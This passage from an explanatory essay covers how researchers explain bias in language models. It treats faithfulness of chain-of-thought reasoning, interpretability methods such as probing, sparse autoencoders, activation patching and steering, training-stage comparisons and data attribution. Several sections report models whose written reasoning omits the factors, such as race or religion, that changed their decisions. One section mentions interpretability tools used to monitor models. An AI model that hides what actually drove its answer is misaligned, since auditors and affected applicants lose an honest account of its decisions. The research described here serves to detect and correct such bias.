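A reader might check a chain of thought for stereotypes instead of omissions. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely biased reasoning and biased answers go together. The study gave five small open models questions covering 11 kinds of bias. In a typical question, two people from different groups are present when something bad happens, and the text doesn't reveal who was responsible. A model that names one of them anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

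The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6 in every case, where 1 would be a perfect match. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.3 to 0.56. Biased reasoning is therefore a warning sign, but an answer can be biased even when the reasoning doesn't appear to be. The measurements were crude, because Rajwal and colleagues counted any wrong answer as biased, including overcautious ones, and used another language model to label the reasoning. Errors in either measurement could have weakened the correlation.

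A model's reasoning can also help predict a biased answer even when the reasoning contains no prejudice. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) labelled about 251,000 chains of thought for several kinds of behaviour. The best predictor of a stereotyped answer was what they call overthinking, such as returning to the same options more than three times. An auditor could use overthinking to choose which answers to inspect more closely, but it would not explain why they were biased, because it may be a symptom of whatever caused the bias.

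Writing out reasoning doesn't reliably make decisions fairer either. Tan and colleagues asked models to give a short rationale before judging a résumé. When models compared two candidates, the average disparity between groups rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall pattern was not statistically significant.

In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect by comparing pairs of records that differed only in the person's sex or race. They ran three open models with and without reasoning on data about income, reoffending and credit. Across 41,404 pairs, reasoning removed 620 differences in the decision and created 3,508 new ones. Yet the gap between groups grew in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shrank in four and barely changed in one. Differences that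 favour opposite groups cancel out in an average, so a bank that checked only its selection-rate gap could miss most of them.

### Reasoning that the model needs

There is a good argument for taking a model's written reasoning seriously. In a 2025 paper that Arcuschin and colleagues discuss, Emmons and others distinguish reasoning that only rationalises an answer from reasoning that helps produce it. If a task is too complex for a model to solve without writing down intermediate results, the model must use information in those results, so a reader can learn something from them about how it reached its answer.

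Experiments that alter the reasoning support part of this argument by showing that the text influenced the answers. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave fairer answers, and biased reasoning made the answers worse.

But reasoning can be necessary without being complete. Suppose a model has to add up an applicant's debts and compare them with her income. It may need to write down the total, and the total may be correct. It must then judge whether the debts are acceptable, and a slight preference for one religion can change that judgement without any calculation. The shift of 3.7 points in the religion experiment is one extra approval in about 27 applications, so the financial reasoning could be necessary in all 27 and still omit what changed the decision in one.

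Even in mathematics, a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the correction. A reader who followed the written steps exactly would get a different answer. Finding out what happens inside a model in such cases requires other methods, including interventions on its internal activity, which Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks have used to study bias in hiring.

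Models trained specifically to reason are not clearly better at disclosing natural biases. An earlier study found that planted cues appeared in the reasoning of such models in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for ordinary models. But when Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built from the same base, each had three unverbalized biases on loan applications. Of the 99 attributes that significantly affected QwQ-32B's decisions, 96 appeared in its reasoning, compared with 104 of 107 for the ordinary model. The disclosed attributes included ordinary ones such as income.

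### Training models to report influences

Developers could reward a model for reporting what affected its answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried this with two small models of about eight billion parameters. In one of their examples, a question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" may change the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". If it does, the explanation should mention the word, and if it doesn't, the explanation should leave it out:

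reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the added words exactly when they changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

This penalises a model both for mentioning everything and for mentioning nothing. After training, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether the added words had changed their decision. The models got better at this but still failed to mention the influence when they explained their answers, so recognising an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

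The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but only weakly to new kinds of influence. One model trained on random words reached a correlation of 0.18 when tested on added words that gave a user's opinion, and training on opinions didn't carry over to random words. The researchers also judged influence by how the models had answered before training. Since training may change the answers, part of the improvement may not reflect better disclosure.

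Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a different test. They trained models by rewarding reasoning that let a second model predict how the first would answer an altered question. For example, if the reasoning reveals that a professor's opinion settled the answer, the second model can predict that the answer will change when the opinion is removed. With models of up to 235 billion parameters, training improved the detection of planted cues by about 35 points on a 100-point scale that accounts for both missed influences and false alarms. Predictions for more general changes to the question improved by only 2 points.

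Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but their faithfulness improved more with it. The improvement did not extend to cues that count against an answer. This could be a serious gap for work on bias, since a protected attribute may count against an applicant as well as in her favour.

Hase and Potts tried only to make models' reasoning reveal their reliance on the cues, not to stop that reliance. A lender's model could likewise start disclosing its use of religion without becoming fairer. Neither study trained models to disclose the influence of protected attributes. Paired applications like those of Arcuschin and colleagues could supply training examples, but this would be difficult if the biases were small. Most pairs would then get the same decision, and many of the differences in decisions would be noise, so the training might reward a model for citing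 religion when religion had made no difference.

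## What do a language model's internal workings reveal about a biased answer?

A model's written reasoning can omit whatever changed its decision. But if a sentence about religion turned a refusal into an approval, it must have changed some of the numbers the model computed between the input and the answer. Researchers with access to those numbers can look for the difference, work known as mechanistic interpretability.

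A language model represents each word of its input as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word's list to another's, and neurons, which respond to patterns within a list. The values these parts take for a particular input are called activations. Unlike the model's parameters, activations change with every application the model processes.

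### Why a full account is difficult

Even a small model has far too many activations to read one by one, and a single neuron's meaning may be unclear. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If a similar neuron in a bank's model became active at the word "mosque", its activation might have nothing to do with religion.

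The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now disputes this. He attributes the apparent mixing of concepts in one early image model to flaws in its design and to weak tools, and reports that ordinary design improvements made at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others, reached a similar conclusion about language models. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters adds that outsiders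 can't tell whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

Even if every neuron had a clear label, an investigator would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce one refusal. A model may also reach the same answer in several ways. It can infer an applicant's race from a name, a college or an address, and blocking one of these inferences leaves the others possible.

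Many deployed systems also chain several models and tools. A bank might use one model to summarise an applicant's documents, a tool to look up her credit record and another model to make the decision. If the summaries leave out favourable details about some groups more often than others, an investigator who examines only the deciding model could find nothing wrong with it.

### Finding an attribute inside the model

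Probing tests whether a model's activations contain a given piece of information. A researcher records the activations for many loan applications and trains a simple classifier to predict each applicant's religion from them. If the classifier predicts well on new applications, the activations contain that information. This evidence is only correlational, because the model may not use the information to produce its answer.

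A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates to examine. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands, and to rebuild the activations from those features. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to correspond to one recognisable thing. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

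Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, used this method to study religion in five models. They entered sentences such as "This is the Quran" and "This is a church", and counted how many of the active features also responded to sentences about terrorism and extremism. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, Islam shared 22 features with those sentences and each of the other four religions shared 17. Islam had the most shared features in all five models, though by only one in Llama 3.1 8B. The results were less consistent when they searched the texts that activated each religion's features for words about crime, with Hinduism ranking highest in two models. This evidence is correlational too, since neither measure shows that the shared features changed an answer.

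### Swapping internal states

To get causal evidence, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see what happens to the answer. Activation patching does this in three steps:

1. Run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, and record the activations.
2. Run one of the inputs again, but overwrite the activation of one component with its value from the other run.
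3. Check whether the answer moves towards the other run's answer. If it does, that component carries some of the effect.

The first researchers to study gender bias in language models this way were Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In one example, they gave a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "The nurse said that". It gave "she" a probability of 22.4% as the next word and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of he to she of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They define the total effect of the change as:

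total effect = (ratio after ÷ ratio before) − 1 = 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find a component's indirect effect, researchers leave "nurse" in the text but give the component its activation for "man". If this doubled the ratio to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1. To find the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" in the text but keep the component's activation for "nurse". The component is the mediator here, as jobs and incomes were in dividing the lending gap.

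Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. In sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as a nurse and a farmer, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small had as much effect as patching all of them. These 10 heads were mostly in the middle layers. In the sentences about what a nurse or a man said, the most influential neurons were in the earliest layers. A version of the model with random parameters showed almost no effect, so the bias came from training.

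The neurons that Vig and colleagues located may carry information about gender in general rather than the stereotype about nurses, because "man" specifies a person's gender while "nurse" only suggests it. Their location also doesn't explain why the model associates nurses with women, which is a question about its training.

### Steering a hiring model

Another causal method, steering, shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction. To find a direction for race, a researcher averages the activations for texts about Black people, does the same for texts about white people, and subtracts one average from the other. Adding or removing some of this difference should make the model respond as if the person's race were different or unclear.

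In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used a variant of this method on hiring decisions. They gave models identical résumés with names that suggested different races and sexes, and told them not to discriminate. In simple tests, the models treated the groups almost equally. But when the prompt described a real employer, such as Meta, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. Across all models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

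The gaps were hard to predict from the prompt. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they read Meta's description and answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked for reasoning before the answer, and returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps persisted even after they deleted the language about diversity in Meta's description, which they had suspected was the cause. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so it didn't help explain the gaps either.

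To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations in every layer:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v is an activation, u is the direction for race or gender, v·u is how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about white people averaged 3 along the direction and texts about Black people averaged 1, the edit would set every activation's value along it to 2. The model could then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

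With the edit, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, which is good evidence that the gaps depended on how the models represented race and gender. Models also favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. Paired applications alone can't show whether this gap was due to race, because the colleges also differ in prestige. But Karvonen and Marks had found the race direction using a separate set of texts, and removing it reduced this gap too, which suggests that the models were responding largely to race.

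The edit does not explain why the models favoured Black candidates. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Because the edit requires access to a model's activations, Karvonen and Marks tested it only on four open models, and an employer that rents a closed model could not apply it.

### Removing a bias but keeping the knowledge

A model sometimes needs to recognise the groups that it should not stereotype. It can't work out that the law protects a hijab but not a baseball cap, for example, unless it can tell that the hijab is religious. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether recognising groups can be separated from stereotyping them. They asked Gemma-2-9B to match names with a race or gender, which they counted as legitimate knowledge, and to match 41 professions with a race or gender, which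 they counted as stereotyping. They measured bias by how far the model's answers for the professions departed from an equal share for every group.

They then switched off sparse autoencoder features, choosing either those with the most estimated influence on the model's answer or those whose activity correlated most strongly with a group. Removing the features with the most influence on matching names to genders reduced gender stereotyping by 6.1% and slightly raised accuracy on names. Removing the equivalent features for race reduced stereotyping by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%. Choosing race features by correlation could be much worse. One set selected this way reduced accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely affected stereotyping.

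For education, the opposite method worked better. Shan and Mueller asked the model what qualification each profession requires and compared its answers with US employment statistics. Removing the correlated features reduced the bias by about 31%, while removing the most influential features increased it by 75.5% because the model then answered "Bachelor's degree" for almost every profession.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. The edit that reduced racial stereotyping overall reduced it for engineers and sheriffs but increased it for janitors and carpenters. Shan and Mueller conclude that bias comes from mechanisms specific to a task, rather than from a general marker for each group. Their results support this for one model on a word-matching exercise, but Karvonen and Marks consistently succeeded with one set of race and gender directions across several hiring prompts.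 Perhaps a model represents race in much the same way across tasks but uses that representation differently in each.

### Bias on the inside only

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for bias inside models whose answers seemed fair. They began with sentences in which a user sounds like an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") or a beginner. They subtracted the average activation for the beginner sentences from the average for the expert sentences to get a direction for expertise. A user's expertise score is how far the activation at the end of the user's message lies along this direction.

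They tested two Gemma models and a Llama model on 2,000 questions about 20 professions, adding a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and compared the expertise scores with the reading level of the models' answers. Steering a model towards expertise made its answers more complex, so the score can affect what the model writes. Most of the differences in scores between demographic groups did not appear in the reading levels. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users.

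The evidence for hidden bias is weaker than this suggests. A caption in the paper reports no significant differences by gender or race, but it is unclear whether this applies to the scores, the reading levels or both. Income affected both the scores and the reading levels, so the income bias was not hidden.

Fuentes and Mueller also ran a hiring test with 111 résumés. Steering Gemma-2-2B towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it the other way lowered the rate to 24.8%. Without steering, the models hired people of different races and sexes at similar rates, though the internal signals differed between groups. A large push can change decisions, but the natural differences between groups may be too small to do so. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than successful ones, so that model was probably judging them mainly on something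 else.

Fuentes and Mueller nevertheless count these internal differences as bias. By their definition, a model is biased if irrelevant attributes affect its internal assessment of what a person can do. One argument for this view is that output tests can miss a lot. Measuring reading level would not detect a condescending answer, and a yes-or-no hiring decision doesn't show how close a candidate came to rejection. A change of context may also make an internal difference affect the output, as the description of Meta may have done in the hiring experiments. On the other hand, a model may need to represent a stereotype to recognise and avoid it, and other parts of the network may cancel its effect.

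Demographic parity, equal error rates and the other formal standards apply to outputs, so a model can meet all of them whatever happens inside it. A purely internal difference can't explain a biased output until someone finds an output that the difference affected, so it seems best to treat it as a reason to test the model in more situations.

### Do the located parts stay put?

Two studies suggest that an auditor could not locate a bias in a model once and then rely on checking the same place in later versions. Both used edge attribution patching, which ranks edges, the connections between a model's components, by how much each contributes to a bias. GPT-2 Large has about 810,000 edges, too many to test one at a time, so the method estimates all their effects at once from how sensitive the output is to small changes.

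Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 and Llama-2 completed sentences such as "Afghan people are so". They compared the models' activations with those for the same sentence about Emirati people, a nationality towards which the models had shown no bias. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with nationality. The models were as biased as before, but the highest-ranked edges had changed noticeably. Even adding "As expected" to the start of the sentence produced a largely different set of edges. For sentences about gender, however, changing the wording left many of the same edges at the top.

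Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, published in October, applied the method to "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue a sentence more positively when it begins with "we" than with "they". They used 660 prompts about 165 identities, and patched the top-ranked 1% of edges or the same number of random ones:

| Model | Fall in bias, top-ranked edges | Fall in bias, random edges |
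|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The top-ranked edges affect bias more than random ones do. But patching them also damaged the models' grammar, common sense and ability to predict ordinary text, so some of the fall in bias may result from general damage. Chandna and colleagues found a similar trade-off, although its size varied. In one test on GPT-2 Small, bias fell by 36% and a grammar score fell by 23%, while in one on Llama-2, bias fell by 35% with almost no damage.

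Prama and colleagues describe the bias as concentrated in a few edges, but their figures only partly support this. When they kept only the 30 highest-ranked edges, the measure of positivity towards "us" differed by 61% to 86% from its value in the full model, so those edges are far from a complete explanation.

Fine-tuning changed the top-ranked edges much more in some models than in others. After training on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top 300 edges for positivity towards "us", while Llama-2 kept 2%. After training designed to reduce the bias, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its top edges and Llama-3 kept none. Some of this turnover may come from the ranking rather than the models, because small changes in the scores can reorder edges of similar importance. Either way, an auditor who relied on the ranking would be misled, because the same edges can stay at the top after training has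 reduced a bias, and different edges can replace them while the bias persists.

An explanation that names particular heads or edges should therefore specify the model version and the kind of prompt. A more general explanation, for example that a hiring gap depends on the model's representation of race, may remain true for longer. Researchers can look for that representation in each new version, as Karvonen and Marks did in each of the four open models they studied, and test again whether the gap depends on it.

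### From complete accounts to readable summaries

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now prioritises work that can improve safety within about 18 months. He explains that complete accounts of how models work have proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

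Lindsey also argues that such tools are increasingly needed because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. One tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together to describe activations in whole passages of text. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the original activation the description must contain. These descriptions can reveal that a model has inferred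 a user's gender or occupation from context.

A description like this might show that the model had guessed a refused applicant's religion from her name, even if its written reasoning never mentioned religion. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than faithful explanation, so parts of the description may be wrong. Even a correct description, like a probe, can't show whether the model used its guess. To test that, an investigator would still have to edit the part of the activation that represents her religion and see whether the refusal became an approval.

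## Can a bias be traced to a stage of training?

Editing a model's activations can show that a refusal depended on how the model represents religion, but not why the model connects religion with loans. The model learned that connection in training, and language models are trained in several stages on different data.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Alignment training, or post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers to requests. The model then goes through preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which can reward the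 model for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

To find out whether alignment is responsible for a bias, researchers can give the same applications to a base model and to the aligned model that its developer built from it:

effect of alignment = bias after alignment − bias before alignment

The two versions share a design and the same pre-training, so neither of these can account for the difference on its own.

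### Hiring before and after alignment

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared 20 aligned models with 9 base models on hiring decisions in 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public labour statistics and wrote eight versions of each CV, covering every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. The CVs stated these attributes openly. Each model then chose between two candidates 70,800 times.

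The two candidates also had different qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the influences:

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = Σ β × (difference in group) + Σ δ × (difference in qualifications)

They also controlled for the order of the CVs. Each β is the weight that the models gave to a group. For women it was 0.119 in the aligned models, and e^0.119 is 1.13, so these models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. This means that a woman wins about 53 times out of 100 against an equally qualified man. The aligned models selected Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Every aligned model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but the models differed on disability.

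The sample included ten matched pairs of base and aligned models. In these pairs, the effects changed as follows:

| Candidate | Base models | Aligned models | Growth in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.6% | +13.5% | 396% |
| Black | +1.9% | +10.1% | 413% |
| Disabled | −3.4% | −8.3% | 152% |

The growth figures are large partly because the base models started near zero. They chose almost at random, and even qualifications barely affected their choices. Alignment increased the weight on each qualification by 235% to 352%. A model that starts responding to a CV's contents will probably respond more to all of them, including the lines about race and disability.

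We can allow for this by converting each effect into years of education. By the paper's coefficients, being female was equivalent to about 1.2 extra years in the base models and 1.3 after alignment, and being Black to 0.9 and 1.0. The disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. After alignment, disabled candidates lost more jobs because of their disability, but disability counted for less relative to education and the other four qualifications in the regression.

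Wang and colleagues also compared the models with human employers, using a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent out matching applications. On average, women received 4% more positive responses than men from employers and 13% more from the aligned models. Black applicants received 32% fewer than white applicants from employers but 9% more from the models, and disabled applicants received 41% fewer than others from employers and 6% fewer from the models. The comparison is rough, because the models had to choose one of two people and were told each person's race explicitly. It also depends on which experiments are used, since a large experiment with Fortune 500 companies implies only about 9% fewer responses for Black applicants.

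### Does the alignment data explain the change?

To find out why disability fared worst, Wang and colleagues examined the alignment data of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its supervised fine-tuning set has about 2.15 million examples, of which 110,295 concern safety. Gender came up in 5.8% of the safety examples, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. Examples about how people see or treat the group were 22% rarer for disability than for gender, and 33% rarer than for race. Examples that argued for the group's equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race.

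They then changed one candidate's stated gender, race or disability and measured, at each layer of the model, how far this pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. Alignment barely changed the push in the early layers of the larger Olmo 3 model. At the final layer, it raised the push by 0.267 for women and 0.440 for Black candidates, and lowered it by 0.083 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive (0.049), but smaller than for gender (0.094) or race (0.184).

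The matched pairs are good evidence that alignment as a whole changed the hiring decisions. The evidence about which part of alignment caused the change is only correlational. It comes from three groups in one dataset, and disability differs from race and gender in other ways. Wang and colleagues point out that equality for disabled people often requires accommodation, not just identical treatment. The layer measurements show where in the model the change appears, but not which examples produced it. To test the explanation, someone would have to add examples about disability, repeat the alignment and see whether the penalty shrank.

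Counting training examples may not explain a bias. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied the same fine-tuning set and a smaller Olmo 3 model. They asked each version of the model for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. But female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the fine-tuning data, and where the data mentioned these occupations, the workers were mostly men. Neither count explains the shift. Some of it may come from the prompts, which were worded differently for the base model because it cannot follow instructions.

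Alignment may also affect a base model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier aligned models to filter its pre-training data and to write some of it. Two of the ten hiring pairs are Qwen2.5 models. If their base versions were affected in this way, the comparison would understate what alignment does.

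### Different biases point to different stages

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran a similar comparison on ten model families, but signalled race and sex through names and age through graduation dates. Alignment lowered the rate at which models picked older applicants by 3.6 percentage points, and the rate fell in eight of the ten families. In IBM's Granite 4, the age penalty rose from zero to 10 points. Results from intermediate versions of Olmo suggested that the penalty came from supervised fine-tuning, which was also the stage that most improved the model's use of qualifications.

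For race and sex, Bone and colleagues found shifts of 1.5 and 1.1 points in favour of Black and female applicants, and a few unusual models accounted for much of them. The increases of around 400% that Wang and colleagues reported look much larger mostly because they are relative changes. Between equally qualified candidates, they come to about 1.9 points for race and 2.5 for sex. The studies disagree more about how consistent the shifts are. In two model families, the base model penalised Black applicants by about 7 points and alignment nearly eliminated the penalty, so a shift in a group's favour may also be the removal of a bias against it.

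In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models from throughout training. They measured which of two sentences each model gave a higher probability, such as one saying that Italy is full of "lazy" people and one saying "diligent". In a small Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes formed within the first 7% of pre-training, as the model was learning basic language skills, and alignment changed it little. The model tended to prefer stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in its training text. Copying activations between base and aligned models had much the same effect as copying them within one model, which suggests that alignment left the internal representation of the stereotypes largely intact.

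These results are compatible with the hiring studies because the hiring studies measured something different. A base model can assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence and still choose between CVs almost at random. Alignment trains it to make the choice, and what it learned in pre-training may then affect which CV it chooses. An investigator who asks which stage caused a bias therefore has to say how she measured it.

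Comparing a model before and after alignment cannot separate the effect of the alignment data from the effect of the base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two by swapping fine-tuning data between two base models. They trained each model separately on each dataset, three times with different random starting points, then tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Nobody has yet shown that this result holds for bias in hiring.

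Naming a training stage can also be a poor way to describe the cause of a bias. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), one Olmo model acquired a bias towards harmless options during preference training, but a sister model went through the same stages without acquiring it. The first model was trained on rankings of an assistant's conduct and the second on rankings of reasoning quality, so the data probably mattered more than the stage. Pre-training can even influence alignment through the reward models that many developers use to score answers. A reward model is a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in what reward models favour to the base models they were built on.

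### Finding the examples responsible

Training-data attribution tries to identify the particular examples behind an output or a gap. The most direct way is to delete some examples, train the model again and see what changes. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, define the responsibility of a set of examples as:

responsibility = (bias of the original model − bias after removal) / bias of the original model

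Suppose a bank's model has a selection-rate gap of 12 points, and the gap falls to 9 when the bank retrains it without a certain set of past loans. Those loans have a responsibility of 3/12, or 25%.

The program Gopher searches for sets of training records that can be described briefly and have the highest responsibility for the bias. In the Census Income data, one such set was husbands who worked for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week. These records gave household income instead of personal income, so the model learned to associate married men with high earnings.

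High responsibility doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the examples, since deleting accurate records of group A's successful loans might also narrow the bank's gap. It also doesn't identify a unique cause. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) searched German credit records in a similar way for sets containing 5% to 15% of the data. On some measures of bias, removing any one of the five highest-ranked sets eliminated all or nearly all of the bias.

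Retraining for every possible set is impossible, since even 1,000 records have 2^1000 subsets. Gopher therefore estimates most of the effects with influence functions, which predict how a model would change without an example:

influence of z on z′ = g(z′) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output to explain. The gradient g(z) lists how much the error on z would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. H is a table of how quickly such gradients change. A large positive result means training on z made z′ more likely. To explain a gap between groups, an analyst can replace g(z′) with the gradient of the gap.

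### Cost and reliability on large models

H has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with seven billion parameters would need an H with 49 quintillion entries, and researchers have to approximate it. Each training example also has a gradient with one entry per parameter, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes the computation and storage needed for all of these gradients as prohibitive. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a point where no small change to the parameters could reduce the error, which is rarely true of large models.

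Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the approximations find the right examples. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the pattern or fact, influence functions should rank those sentences highly. In the largest model, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were correct for the easiest grammatical pattern, but at most 30% were correct for reflexives such as "himself", which a keyword search found every time. For facts, the best figure was 35%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as those that mentioned Paris when the fact was that Paris is the capital of France.

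Even this test searched only a sample of about five million sentences for each question. The project took 1,730 hours of computing on graphics processors, including failed runs, for models far smaller than the ones companies use. Deleting the sentences about a fact often didn't stop the model from getting the fact right. This problem could be worse for bias, because the sentences that support a stereotype are probably even more scattered than those that support a fact.

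Chance also makes a bias harder to trace. Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray (2025), in *f-INE*, report that the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. Their method accounts for this randomness and detected planted examples that had shifted the opinions of an eight-billion-parameter model. Planted examples are probably easier to find than the many ordinary texts behind a natural bias. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared attribution methods on several tasks, including filtering out toxic and biased examples. They found that no method was best on every task and that simpler methods were sometimes competitive. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call attribution "a fundamental open problem".

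Alignment data is easier to analyze because there is much less of it. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used influence functions to remove unhelpful examples from a reward model's preference data, which improved the resulting model. A developer who suspected that alignment caused a disability penalty could use the same approach to choose examples to remove or add, then retrain to check the result.

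Outsiders can rarely trace a bias to a stage of training, because most developers don't publish their training data. Of the five model families that Wang and colleagues tested, only Olmo 3 had fully open data. The researchers also had no base versions of the GPT and Gemini models, so they could not measure what alignment had changed. An employer that rents one of those models can find out whether it penalises disabled candidates, but only the developer can trace the penalty to the model's training. A bank that trained a small loan model on its own records can search them for the source of a bias.

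## What becomes of an explanation when the model is updated?

A bank that traces a bias to some of its records will probably retrain its model without them. Its earlier explanations then describe a model it no longer uses. Banks and hospitals also retrain models for other reasons, for example because the people they serve have changed and the predictions have got worse.

Hatherley describes three ways of updating a model. In conventional updating, the owner does little monitoring and retrains the model occasionally, perhaps after users complain. In dynamic updating, the owner monitors the model all the time but releases separate updates, each to fix a particular problem. In continuous updating, monitoring and retraining form a constant loop, so it may be hard to tell which version made a given decision.

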